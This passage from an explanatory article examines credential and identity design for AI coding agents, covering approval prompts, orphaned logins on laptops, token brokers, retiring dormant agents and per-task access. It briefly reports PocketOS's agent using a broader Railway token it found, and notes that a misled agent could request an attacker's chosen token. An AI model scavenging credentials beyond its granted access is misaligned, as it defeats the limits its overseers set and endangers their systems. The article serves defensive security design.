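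Most desktop operating systems also cannot prove which program requested a signature. The Authenticator would check which process started the request, but Ganesan concedes that this software check is weaker than the hardware protecting the keys. Malware running under the engineer's account might pass as the agent, although it could not forge the approval for a high-risk action. CrowdStrike's statement that its agent identities cannot be "spoofed or shared" calls for caution for the same reason.

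The approvals may have the same weakness as the permission prompts in Anthropic's study with paid testers. Ganesan would limit requests to actions listed in the mandate and show the person exactly what they are signing. People may read a rare message on their phone more carefully than the fiftieth prompt in a terminal, but nobody has tested this.

### Old credentials left beside the new one

A narrow token does not reduce an agent's reach while broader credentials remain on the laptop, where the agent may well look for them. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. PocketOS's agent did something similar with the Railway token.

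Engineers need their own logins for work they do by hand, so a company often cannot just delete those logins from the laptop. It has to use a sandbox to hide them from the agent, or run the agent in a virtual machine that never contained them. Narrower credentials and isolation therefore depend on each other.

Many services would not accept the new tokens. In Skverer's sample of MCP servers, static keys and tokens were far more common than OAuth. For such services, Ganesan would have the Authenticator obtain an ordinary token through a broker and keep it away from the model. The service would still receive a token with all its usual permissions, so any narrower limits, and any record that an agent was involved, would exist only in the broker.

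Even where a service offers narrow permissions, someone has to choose them. NIST observes that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working, and that moving to a modern system does not automatically fix overly broad access. An engineer who doesn't yet know which repositories a task will involve has good reason to tick "all repositories". Railway already offered narrower tokens than the one PocketOS used. A company can set an upper limit in its identity provider, but a limit that suits a whole department will allow more access than most individual tasks need.

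### Retiring agents when their users leave

Giving every agent an identity creates many accounts. The invented team of ten engineers had 16 agents as Microsoft Defender counts them, so it would have more agent accounts than human ones. At the company with 18,000 agents, reviewing each one for five minutes a year would take 1,500 hours, most of one person's working year.

One drawback of separate identities is that an agent can keep working after the company disables a departing employee's account. An agent that depends on the employee's login loses access when the account is disabled, except through any API keys that outlive it.

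When an agent's sponsor leaves the company, Microsoft Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor, and the agent keeps its permissions. Microsoft warns that nobody is notified of the change unless the company has set up the relevant workflows, so the manager may not know about the agent. The workflows can email the manager and any co-sponsors, but the emails do not explain what the agent was for, which the former sponsor may never have written down.

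Microsoft also warns that dormant agents can keep their access long after their purpose has ended. Expiry dates are the simplest remedy, because they work even if everyone forgets the agent. In Ganesan's design, a laptop agent's key lasts until its mandate expires, and a cloud agent's key lasts for one task. Keys used by the agent's artefacts would have to expire too, since a nightly script with a permanent key can outlast both the agent and its sponsor.

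### Agents that do most of a person's job

Narrow credentials suit an agent that fixes one test. They are harder to design for an agent that handles most of an engineer's work, because it may need to publish packages, restart services and query live data in the same week. It then needs almost as much access as the engineer. Moses told the conference that an agent's scope "should never be more than the individual that is operating it". That rule does not help here, because an agent that uses an engineer's entire login already meets it.

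Issuing access one task at a time still helps, since the agent could not restart the payment service while editing documentation. However, someone or something has to decide when each task begins. If the engineer approves every change of access, the requests may become another stream of prompts that people stop reading. If the agent requests its own tokens, a misled agent can request the one an attacker wants, and the identity provider's policy will allow it. For this kind of agent, the service may have to provide the protection instead, through measures such as Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion takes effect.
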